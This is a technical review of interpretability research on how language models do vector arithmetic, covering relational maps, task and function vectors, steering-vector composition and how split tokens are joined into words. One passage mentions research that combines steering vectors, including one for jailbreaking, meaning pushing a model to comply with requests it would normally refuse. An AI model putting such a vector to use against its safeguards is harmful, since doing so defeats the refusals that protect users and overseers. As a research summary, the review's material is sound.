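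Guesses of this kind can make a map look better than it is. When Hernandez and colleagues reduced the weight of W to zero, so that the map gave the same answer for every subject, faithfulness still averaged 17%. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that scores rise when the model and the map both keep giving the same default answer. In its tests on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the maps beat a majority baseline by 33 to 37 percentage points, so default answers don't explain most of the success.

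The comparison between matrix and shift is also somewhat unfair to vector arithmetic. Xia and Kalita took subject states from layers 3 to 9 of GPT-J and compared the result with the final state, at layer 27. The coordinate system can change between those layers, as the trouble with the plain logit lens in some models shows, and a matrix can correct for the change but a shift cannot. Merullo and colleagues tested an easier case, because they applied their transplanted vector to a late state that already decoded as *China*. The failure of a shift from layer 5 to layer 27 therefore doesn't rule out that one works within the last few layers. A fairer test would use one matrix for all relations, to translate between the layers, and a separate shift for each relation.

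Linear maps from subjects to answers have also been found in models other than GPT-J. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained one on 50 landmarks and their countries in Phi-2, an open model from 2023. The map gave the country's full name, not just its first token, for 74% of new landmarks. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports trained maps for five language models. On new subjects, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer at the best layer was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. These maps were fitted to the answers, so they show that the information can be read linearly from the subject's state, whereas the Jacobian comes from the model's own computation.

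### Adding up separate contributions

A model could also reach the right answer without a separate matrix for each relation if the subject and the relation each raise the scores of many tokens and only the correct answer gets support from both. Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda give this account of factual recall in *Summing Up the Facts*.

The researchers worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each attention head adds to a token's score by taking the dot product of the head's output with the token's unembedding. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so they could separate the part of this contribution that comes from the subject from the part that comes from the words for the relation. They call a head a subject head if the subject part is on average more than ten times the relation part, and a relation head if the reverse holds. They call the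 heads in between mixed heads.

Even in the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head raises *basketball* significantly. Relation heads raise many answers of the right kind, such as cities for "has the capital city", by amounts that hardly change with the subject. Patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, which also suggests that their output doesn't depend on the subject.

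In an idealised version of this account, the state before the output is

x = M s + v_r,

where M stands for what the subject heads do to the subject's state s, and v_r is the fixed vector that the relation heads and FFNs add for relation r. This has the same form as the map that Hernandez and colleagues fitted, but with one matrix for all relations. The vector v_r only has to select among facts that M has already extracted. Shared answers are no problem, because Argentina and Mexico can both raise *Spanish* while the relation raises all languages.

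The idealised version cannot be the whole mechanism, however, because the relation sometimes has to change which fact about the subject matters. Suppose that one composer was born in Bonn and died in Vienna, and another was born in Vienna and died in Bonn. Let p and q be the amounts by which the two names favour *Bonn* over *Vienna*, and let b and d be the amounts by which "was born in" and "died in" do so. Four correct answers require

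p + b > 0, p + d < 0, q + b < 0, q + d > 0.

Adding the two positive sums gives p + q + b + d > 0, but adding the two negative ones gives p + q + b + d < 0, so no fixed contributions can produce the right answers to all four questions. The model needs some step in which subject and relation interact.

Attention can provide that step because a head's weights on earlier positions depend on the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that subject heads sometimes depend on the relation in this indirect way. Mixed heads raise the correct answer more than other facts of the same kind, partly because information about the subject has already moved to the words for the relation. Preliminary evidence suggests that relation heads in larger models also depend more on the subject.

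#### Enriching the subject first

Mor Geva and colleagues give selection a larger role in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). On their account, early FFNs add facts about the subject to its state before the model has processed the relation being asked about. For Miles Davis, these might include that he played the trumpet and came from Alton, Illinois. Attention in later layers then extracts only the fact that matches the relation.

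Hernandez and colleagues found good evidence for the enrichment. Their maps did much worse when they started from the subject's embedding instead of its middle-layer state, so the early layers must add something that the maps rely on. They also gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a false statement twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and asked it to complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the true answer was the model's top token only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden states at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time. So the state for *England* often contains *London* even when the model is about to output *Oslo*.

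*Summing Up the Facts* accepts the enrichment but argues that extraction is less precise. Some attention heads raise the score of *basketball* even when the question is about a country, which is direct evidence that the model doesn't cleanly select one fact. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same process. Attention selects imperfectly, and the separate push towards the right kind of answer makes up for some of the errors.

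Neither account requires the subject's name to reach the last position, which may explain why some tasks don't show the crossing. Merullo and colleagues speculate that when the subject's state does not already contain the answer, attention copies the subject and the FFNs then have to transform it. On this view, GPT-2 Medium would read *Spanish* directly from the position of *Argentina* but would have to copy *Poland* first and then turn it into *Warsaw*. This might also help explain why the capitals vector barely worked in GPT-J, where the capital is usually readable from the country's state. Merullo and colleagues have not tested this explanation.

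### Sums that feed a non-linear step

Some relations need more than a sum of contributions, and two studies from 2026 show how a model can handle them. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". The addition is modulo 59, so the numbers start again at 0 after 58.

If the two numbers n and m contributed separately to the score of each answer t, the score would be f_t(n) + g_t(m). Over all 59 × 59 pairs, the total score of the correct answers would then equal the total score of the answers that are one too high, because each total contains every f_t(n) once and every g_t(m) once. So the correct answer can't score higher than all the others for every pair.

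The trained model does begin with a sum. At the equals sign, the attention head in the second layer attends to the two numbers, looking up the value of a variable where necessary. It adds a transformed version of each to the residual stream:

x ≈ OV(n) + OV(m),

where OV is the head's combined value and output matrix. The cosine similarity between the actual state and this sum was close to 1. Linear probes could not predict the model's output from the state before the FFN but succeeded after it. The researchers then computed the sum themselves, passed it through the FFN and the unembedding alone, and got the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs.

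The input to each neuron in the FFN is close to a sum of two waves:

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β),

where k, α and β differ between neurons. Calling the two angles A and B, one can see what a non-linear function adds by squaring the sum, as a simple stand-in for what the neuron does. The square contains the term

2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The angle A + B depends only on n + m and repeats when n + m increases by 59. The sum before the FFN contains both numbers but not their total modulo 59, which the FFN computes from that sum.

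The model also generalised, solving 99.4% of a test set drawn from the roughly 30% of number pairs that Exoo and colleagues had removed from its training data. But they built the model for this one task, with no normalisation and an FFN only in the second layer, and they analysed a single training run in detail. Their result shows that a transformer can learn to use vector addition as the input to a non-linear step, though larger models may not work the same way.

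#### January is to March as May is to what?

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer pretrained model from 2024. The prompts state, for example, that an event runs from January 13 to March 13 and lasts as long as the time from May 13 to a date the model has to supply. This is a word2vec analogy written as a sentence, with months A, B and C and the answer D = C + (B − A), modulo 12. The correct month was the model's top token 62% of the time and among its top three 85% of the time.

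The researchers varied the three months independently and split the state at the last token into parts:

x = mean + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC.

The term h_A is the average effect of having a particular month in the first position, whatever the other two months are. The term h_AB is the effect of a particular combination of A and B after subtracting the mean and each month's separate effect. The term h_ABC is whatever remains, so the split is exact.

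Suppose the model solved the problem by parallelogram arithmetic, March − January + May. Each month would then contribute its own vector, and the result would lie in h_A + h_B + h_C. But neither h_A nor h_B can contain the interval, because a start in January is compatible with any interval. A representation of the interval has to be in h_AB, and a representation of the answer has to be in h_ABC.

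Arora and colleagues found that in the middle layers, h_AB depends mainly on the interval, so January to March and June to August give similar vectors. At layer 18, h_ABC becomes organised by the answer. Removing h_AB reduced accuracy most around layers 15 to 17, and removing h_ABC reduced it sharply from about layer 18 on. Keeping only the mean and h_AB preserved the model's top-three accuracy up to about layer 17. In the later layers, keeping only the mean and h_ABC made the model more accurate than it was without any intervention. So by this stage the model doesn't need the separate contributions of the three months at the last position, although it may need them earlier to compute the interactions.

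The terms h_BC and h_CA are a useful control because they are also neatly organised by the difference between their months, but removing them had little effect. This organisation can arise just because two months occur in the same prompt, as it does in the statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied.

Adding vectors can still change the interval once the model has computed it. The researchers averaged h_AB over all pairs with the same interval, subtracted the average for the actual interval and added the average for an interval four months longer. In layers 15 to 17, this tended to move the model's prediction four months later. Vectors from prompts about hours of the day also worked in the prompts about months. So the model has something close to a vector for "two months later", but it computes that vector through an interaction between January and March, and needs another interaction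 to combine it with May.

Arora and colleagues found the same progression in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, and with weekdays and musical notes. The study does not establish which components produce the interactions. FFNs can produce them, but so can attention, because its weights depend on the tokens it reads. The researchers cite separate 2026 work that found a small set of FFN neurons for this kind of arithmetic at layer 18 of the same model, where the answer appears. A fixed vector is least likely to work for months, because they form a cycle. The result rules out parallelogram arithmetic as the method for these questions, but it doesn't show the same for capitals or upper case, which don't involve a cycle.

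## Can vectors extracted from different tasks be added to perform a new one?

Language models can pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, up: down, dark:", a model will usually continue with *light*, although the prompt never mentions opposites. Two groups found in 2023 that one vector can capture much of what a model learns from such examples, and that inserting this vector into a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. If every task has its own vector, researchers can try parallelogram arithmetic on tasks instead of words.

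### Extracting a vector for a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token, where the model predicts its answer. They ran GPT-J on many prompts with correct examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from the intact prompts. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer,

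P(answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(answer | shuffled prompt),

averaged over prompts and tasks. The ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

v_t = Σ_h mean output of head h on prompts for t.

The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The researchers used more heads in larger models, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B.

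They tested the vector by adding it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. They used only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. On six tasks, GPT-J's average accuracy without examples rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the average hidden state from the example prompts, instead of the selected heads' outputs, raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%.

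Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the word's opposite 0.3% of the time. Adding the vector for opposites raised this to 67.7%. The vector for translation into French sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French, so it conveyed more than the word-by-word task in the examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method that replaces a hidden state instead of adding to it. Their prompts have the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". To get a vector that does not depend on *Corn*, they replaced it with an unrelated word such as *Plum* and saved the hidden state at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the state at the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks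 and seven models, this preserved 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples, compared with 10 to 20% without the examples or the vector.

A forum post, *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs*, gives a small example with Llama 2. The model continued "France ->" with *Italy*. When the author replaced the state at the arrow with one saved from the prompt "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->", the model answered *Paris*.

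The vector can override examples in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of returning the last item of a list and inserted the vector for returning the first item. The model returned the first item 78% of the time.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the two methods extract similar representations. But the researchers could not get function vectors to work without examples in Gemma 3 models, so the additive method may not work in every newer model.

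### Is a function vector an offset between words?

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector works differently from a word2vec offset. One reason they give is that it can handle opposites. GPT-J's accuracy on these was only 48%, which alone would not show a difference, since a fixed offset can still work in one direction. They also extracted a vector for "the next item", and their printed examples include *December* to *January* and *z* to *a*, where the cycle starts again.

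The layer at which a function vector works is better evidence. Adding one in the last third of the network has almost no effect, whereas the FFN vectors that Merullo and colleagues transplanted worked best in those layers. An offset that only moved *Poland* towards *Warsaw* should still work near the output. A function vector seems to need the middle layers, presumably because it triggers a computation there that produces the answer.

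The top tokens for the capitals function vector under the logit lens are *Moscow*, *Bangkok*, *Paris*, *London* and *Madrid*, so it partly resembles the vector that raises the scores of all capitals. But when Todd and colleagues built another vector with nearly the same scores for the whole vocabulary, it produced the right capital only 29% of the time, compared with 83% for the original. The function vector must contain something that the token scores leave out, though this does not show that it encodes the concept of a capital.

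### A parallelogram of tasks

For the composition test, Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One can ask for the first item or the last, and for the item itself or its capital:

| | Copy | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | Italy | Rome |
| Last | France | Paris |

They extracted function vectors for three of these tasks and computed the fourth:

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy.

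If each vector were the sum of a part for the position and a part for what to do with the word, "first" and "copy" would cancel and leave "last" and "capital". Computing this vector requires no examples of the combined task. The researchers added it to prompts without examples and did the same for seven other tasks, each combining a mapping with the last position. The table below gives the accuracy in percent with ten examples, with a vector extracted from examples of the combined task, and with the computed vector.

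| Applied to the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| Capitalise | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Country to capital | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
| Present to past | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Singular to plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
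| First letter, capitalised | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Product to company | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |

The sum often works well. With the summed vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country almost twice as often as it did with ten examples. In Llama 2 70B, the sum was at least as accurate as the vector extracted from the task itself on all eight tasks, averaging 65% against 62%.

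On most tasks where the sum fails, the extracted vector fails too. Translation is the clearest case. Llama 2 70B gets 84% right with examples but only 13% with the extracted vector, so we shouldn't expect the sum to do much better. Addition itself seems to be at fault only where the extracted vector does clearly better than the sum, as with capitals in Llama 2 13B (73% against 37%). That drop is hard to explain, because the sum succeeds on capitals in both other models.

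All eight combined tasks concern the last item, which is nearest to the point where the model answers. A vector for the mapping alone, such as "capital", might therefore produce *Paris* by default. The tables compare the sum with examples and with the extracted vector, but not with a mapping-only vector, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from combining two tasks. Composing a vector for the first or third item would be a harder test.

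Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work because selecting a word and transforming it may involve separate mechanisms, which two vectors can trigger at once. Chaining two transformations would be harder because their order can matter. Doubling a number and then adding one gives 2x + 1, while adding one first gives 2x + 2. The sum of the two task vectors is the same in either order, so it can produce the right answer for at most one of these tasks unless something else in the prompt indicates the order.

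Models also have trouble combining tasks when they get examples of each in the prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested nine combined tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order. More examples of the combined task improved performance, but more examples of the simple tasks reduced it. The models sometimes matched the question to examples of one simple task and performed only that one.

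### A proof for a simplified transformer

These experiments don't explain why training should produce a model that adds task vectors. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* offers an explanation for a transformer with one layer. Attention computes a vector from the earlier tokens, normalisation rescales it to length 1, and the model adds it to the embedding x of the last word:

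h = normalised attention output + x.

Dake Bu and colleagues assume that each task k has a vector a_k and that a second vector, b_k, distinguishes the words within the task. The question words are 0.1a_k + b_k and 0.1a_k − b_k, and their answers are a_k + b_k and a_k − b_k. For a task about capitals, let a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1). Then *China* could be (0.1, 1) and *Japan* (0.1, −1), with *Beijing* at (1, 1) and *Tokyo* at (1, −1). If attention outputs a, the sum for *China* is

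(1, 0) + (0.1, 1) = (1.1, 1),

which is closest in direction to *Beijing*.

The theorem covers a model trained by gradient descent on question-and-answer sentences, in which one token, such as *capital*, carries the task vector. With high probability, the trained model's attention output points mainly along the correct a_k and has almost no component along any other concept. The error rate on new prompts can then fall below any chosen level, even when those prompts contain pairs such as *Japan* and *Tokyo* instead of questions, provided there are enough pairs.

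Training on prompts made of such pairs does not work in this model. The pairs also contain the vectors b_k, and the model learns to include some of these in attention's output. Suppose *Japan* and *Tokyo* cause attention to output (0.6, −0.8) instead of (1, 0). Adding *China* gives (0.7, 0.2), and if all token vectors have been rescaled to the same length, the word *capital* at (1, 0) scores higher than *Beijing*. In the researchers' simulation, the error rate stayed at about 20%.

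The proof depends on strong assumptions. All concept vectors have the same length and are perpendicular to one another. The vectors need many dimensions, the vocabulary and the training set must be large, and the noise must be low. The initial weights must be small and random, and the learning rates must stay within certain bounds. In the training sentences, the only b_k that appears before the answer is the question word's.

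The most important assumption for vector arithmetic is that each answer contains the same b_k, with the same sign, as its question word, which builds the parallelogram into the data. The theorem therefore explains how a model could learn to retrieve and use a_k, but not why words have this arrangement. Each task also has only two possible answers, so the model never has to find *Warsaw* among a couple of hundred capitals. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some kinds of factual recall with single-token answers.

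Their results on new tasks cover sums of known task vectors with non-negative weights, so they don't apply to Todd and colleagues' parallelogram, which subtracts a vector. When a prompt mixes examples of several tasks, Bu and colleagues expect the model to average the task vectors, weighted by how likely each task is. Such an average expresses uncertainty about which task to perform, which is different from performing all of them.

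### Mappings that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They start from transformers with linear attention, a simplification without softmax. Up to a constant, such a model can learn from examples (x_i, y_i) by forming the matrix

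W = Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

and answering a new question x with Wx. If the task vector blends the examples into one pair, x̄ = Σ β_i x_i and ȳ = Σ β_i y_i, the matrix becomes W = ȳ x̄ᵀ, and

Wx = (x̄ · x) ȳ.

Every answer is now a multiple of ȳ, so W has rank one. Such a matrix can swap two vectors only if they are equal or opposite. If y = Wx and x = Wy, both are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

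From this, the researchers predicted that task vectors would fail on two-way tasks, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model must switch each letter's case. They tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
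| English and Italian | 78 | 74 | 47 | 70 |
| Present and gerund | 95 | 97 | 41 | 80 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Present and past | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Copying | – | – | 98 | 100 |
| Opposites | – | – | 73 | 83 |

Letter case is the clearest result, because the examples alone are enough for the model to answer perfectly. With the vector, the model usually gave the right letter but chose its case almost at random. The past tense result is less informative, since the model was right only about half the time even with the examples. Copying and opposites are the exceptions that the theory allows, if we treat an opposite as roughly the same vector with its sign reversed.

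The experiment supports the blended example better than it supports the rank-one matrix. Taken literally, a rank-one matrix would also fail on ordinary one-way tasks with many different answers, because it sends every question to a multiple of the same vector. Task vectors do well on these tasks, so Llama-7B must be using knowledge from its weights that the linear model lacks. The failures may have a simpler explanation. When a prompt turns some letters into capitals and others into lower case, averaging the examples removes the information about which direction goes with which input.

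Dong and colleagues also gave Llama-13B several vectors at once, by putting four solved examples in the prompt and overwriting the state at every arrow with a separate task vector. Accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with no inserted vector, 70.4% with one at the last arrow and 72.5% with one at every arrow. The gain is small. Because the vectors stay at separate positions, attention can treat them as separate examples. On their account, adding the vectors together at one position should not help in the same way, because a sum of blended examples is another blended example.

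### Adding steering vectors

Many researchers now add vectors to control a model's style or behaviour, for instance to make its answers shorter. They often compute such a steering vector by collecting pairs of texts with and without the behaviour, subtracting their hidden states at the last token and averaging the differences. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses this method as a baseline. To get several behaviours at once, researchers add a weighted sum of the vectors at the same layer. This should be easier than composing tasks, because a model can give a short answer in French without applying one operation to the result of another.

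How well adding two vectors works depends partly on the angle between them. If both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle is c, their sum extends 1 + c along each of them. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone at one layer, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If the vectors had equal lengths, adding the concise and expert vectors would produce 55% of the intended push in each direction, and adding the casual and empathetic vectors would produce 146%.

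Unequal vector lengths make this worse. If the expert vector is three times as long as the concise one, the sum's component along the concise direction is 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, so adding the sum pushes the model away from conciseness. In *ORBIT*, vector lengths vary considerably between traits and layers, and different traits dominate at different layers.

These figures describe the vectors, and the model's behaviour may not change in proportion, but *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found the same pattern in what models write. The researchers combined vectors for output language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). Adding two vectors worked when they were nearly perpendicular, as language and jailbreaking were. It became less reliable as their cosine rose, as it did for language and conciseness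 in later layers. Earlier studies reported results ranging from mild success to destructive interference. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to poor choices of layer and strength, and say simple addition works reliably when both are right for each attribute.

Even a well-chosen constant strength may not be best. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) added fixed steering directions but trained gates to set the strength of each one according to the current hidden state and the other interventions. Across many languages, behaviours and models, this worked better than both constant strengths and prompting, and it preserved more of the models' general knowledge.

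## What happens when the answer has no single token?

In the toy example with royalty and gender, king − man + woman is (1, −1), which represents a royal woman. The model outputs *queen*, which scores 2, while *woman* scores 1. If *queen* has no unembedding, the sum is the same, but the model outputs *woman*, which gets 67% of the probability.

Real vocabularies can represent any word in pieces, so the usual problem is that the answer is split into several tokens, not that it is missing. Suppose *queen* is split into *qu* and *een*. The sum now has to make *qu* the top token, but *qu* also starts *quick*, *quiet* and *question*. If the unembedding of *qu* were the average of the vectors for *queen* and these three words, and the three had nothing to do with royalty or gender, it would be (0.25, −0.25). Its score would be 0.5, still below the score of 1 for *woman*. Even if *qu* had the highest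 score, the model would then have to choose *een* at the next position, where no vectors have been added.

The average is only an illustration. Language models routinely write split words, so their final states must contain something related to spelling that raises the score of the right first piece. The step from *man* to *woman* contains no information about how to spell *queen*, but the model's later layers may supply it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier reports of late-layer neurons that seem to turn concepts back into tokens. Such a neuron might respond to *st* and raise the score of *rag* when the model is writing *straggler*. If later layers do this, a sum added in the middle of the network could still produce a split word, while the same sum added just before the output could not.

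### What a split costs an added vector

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the vector that capitalises words in GPT-2 Medium is affected when the capitalised word splits into several tokens. They took 100 words whose capitalised form is a single token and 100 whose capitalised form splits, such as *Purple*, which becomes *Pur* and *ple*. They used the same repeating strings of random words as in their other transplants. After the intervention, the split forms were less probable than the single-token forms.

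The split may not be the whole cause. Tokenizers split words that are rare in the training text, and this rarity may also weaken the model's link from *purple* to *Purple*. The transplant also replaced the late FFNs with a constant, which may have removed the components that would normally pick the first piece.

Splitting also limited which verbs the researchers could use. They dropped every verb whose present and past forms start with the same token, presumably because that token would be the same whether or not the vector had changed the tense. Their past-tense results therefore cover only verbs whose two forms start with different tokens.

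### How a model joins the pieces of a word

Words split into several tokens cause a similar problem in the input. Llama 2 7B splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, none of which means north or east. It splits *Hawaii* into two tokens but *hawaii* into four. If the model kept these pieces separate, no single state would represent the word, so there would be no vector for the word to do arithmetic on.

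Feucht and colleagues found signs that the model replaces the pieces with something else. They trained linear probes for every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe used the hidden state at one position to predict the token there, the next token or one of the three before it. At the last token of a name such as *Star Wars*, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, but it did not drop this way at other tokens, including *Star*. The same drop appeared in Wikipedia text at the last token of ordinary words split into several tokens.

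The researchers then used erasure to search for the units that a model treats as words. Let δ be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token. For a sequence of n tokens, the erasure score is

ψ = (δ_self + Σ ± δ) / (1 + 2n),

where δ_self is how much the last token forgets itself, and the sum covers the two tokens before each position. A fall counts as positive if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and as negative if it lies outside. For example, if *Calgary* consists of *Cal*, *g* and *ary*, and the state at *g* forgets *Cal*, this raises the score of the full word and lowers the score of the fragment *gary*.

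In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9% were split words or names. But it recovered less than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the roughly 900 sequences were split words or names. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, and its sequences include longer phrases such as "gold medalists", which may also be units for the model. Nobody has a list of the true units to check against, so the method is more useful as evidence that something happens at the ends of words than as a way to list a model's units.

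Erasure also doesn't show that a word has replaced the pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *From Tokens to Words*. They first compared 10,000 real split words with nonwords made by shuffling the real words' pieces. A simple classifier given the last token's state in Llama 2 7B could tell the two apart, with accuracy peaking at 89% at layer 13. Given the second-to-last token's state, it reached only 61%, so the distinction seems to depend on the word being complete.

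They then artificially split single-token words, for example *cats* into *ca* and *ts*. They compared the state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings because they wanted to identify the word the model had just read, not the one it would write next. At layer 15, the original word was the best match more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of words, it was the best match in at least one layer. When the researchers introduced typing errors instead, they could recover the correctly spelled word from the best layer about 40% of the time.

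The tokenizer splits a word such as *northeastern* into several tokens, so no single embedding matches it. To test such naturally split words, Kaplan and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the hidden state of the word's last token. Although the model had never received such a vector as input, it wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases when the state came from layers 5 to 7. For 77.4% of words, the state from at least one layer worked. In these cases the state must still determine the spelling, even though linear probes can no longer recover the individual tokens from it.

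#### Does the model use the joined word?

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the source of the joined word by comparing each FFN's output with the input embeddings. In the experiment with typing errors, the correct word was the best match for some FFN's output in 70% of cases, usually a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. They then split words such as *eating* into *eat* and *ing* and removed the FFN outputs that matched the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random FFN outputs had little or no effect.

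This is a somewhat circular test, because the researchers removed whatever looked like the word and then checked whether the state still looked like the word. Their test on capitals avoids the problem by measuring the model's answers. They split single-token country names in two and asked for the capital:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
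| Split, random FFN outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, FFN outputs matching the country removed | 41% |

Finding a capital therefore depends heavily on first assembling a representation of the country. If that step fails, any vector from countries to capitals would be applied to the wrong hidden state.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split the models' input all the way down to single characters. They counted how many of the text's usual tokens appeared among the five best matches for any hidden state. On easy science questions (ARC-Easy), 96.8% of these tokens appeared at Gemma-2-9B's best layer, and the model's accuracy was only 3.5 points lower than with normal input.

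They then removed each recovered token's direction from the states at its characters, from a chosen layer through the last. Starting in the early layers reduced accuracy substantially in Gemma, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, while starting late did little harm. Starting early also removes the direction at more layers, which may explain part of the difference. But blocking attention between characters of the same word in early layers also lowered recovery and accuracy, which supports the view that the models rely on the joined words.

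The share of words a model recovers doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses, at least across model families. On the same questions, Qwen recovered 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues found no single feature of the models' design that explained such differences.

### Is joining the pieces a kind of addition?

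Joining *air* and *port* into *airport* combines two vectors into a third, so one might expect vector arithmetic here too. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined this step by splitting single-token words and comparing the result with the intact word. Their measure of success, which they call canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two states in the second-to-last layer. Some splits work much better than others:

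| Split | Canonicity |
|---|---|
| po + or | 0.91 |
| err + or | 0.48 |
| fo + lder | 0.94 |
| fo + od | 0.51 |

The first two splits share their last piece, so the first piece must be why *error* fails and *poor* succeeds. Only attention can bring information from that piece to the last position. The last two splits share their first piece, so the difference must arise from how the model processes the last piece. Busigin and Pinter built more than 6,000 pairs of each kind for Llama 2 7B. Within each pair, they patched an activation from the successful split into the failed one and measured how much of the gap to the successful word this closed.

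When the last piece was the same, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. When the first piece was the same, the same patch closed 1%, while patching the FFN output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about *po* to the position of *or*, and the FFN combines it with what is already there. In a control using ordinary pairs of words that share their second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", patching the attention output closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure.

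Part of this process is addition, since the state at *or* after the attention step is approximately its earlier value plus a vector that depends on *po*. But this sum does not yet represent the full word. The vectors from the three most important attention heads point only very slightly towards the word's embedding, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.053. The FFN performs much of the remaining computation, and removing its output in layer 1 reduced canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. The small transformer that Exoo and colleagues trained to add numbers has a similar structure, in which a sum of two vectors is the input to a non-linear step.

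It is less clear whether the FFN looks the word up. Kaplan and colleagues describe the FFNs as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a lookup of separate entries because canonicity changed smoothly when they multiplied the FFN's output by factors from 0 to 4. But it would also change smoothly if the FFN used a lookup table, because adding the table's output o, scaled by α, to the state x gives x + αo, which varies smoothly with α. Scaling the FFN's input would have been a better test.

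The two stages appear in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. Models whose attention uses the distance between tokens, such as Llama 2, mostly finish within one to five layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position take five to ten. Longer words need more layers, but not in proportion to their length. In Llama 2 7B, the last position contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words split into two pieces and by layer 6 for words split into six, with the middle pieces passing information along. The measure requires words that also have a single-token form, so the study doesn't show whether *northeastern* works the same way.

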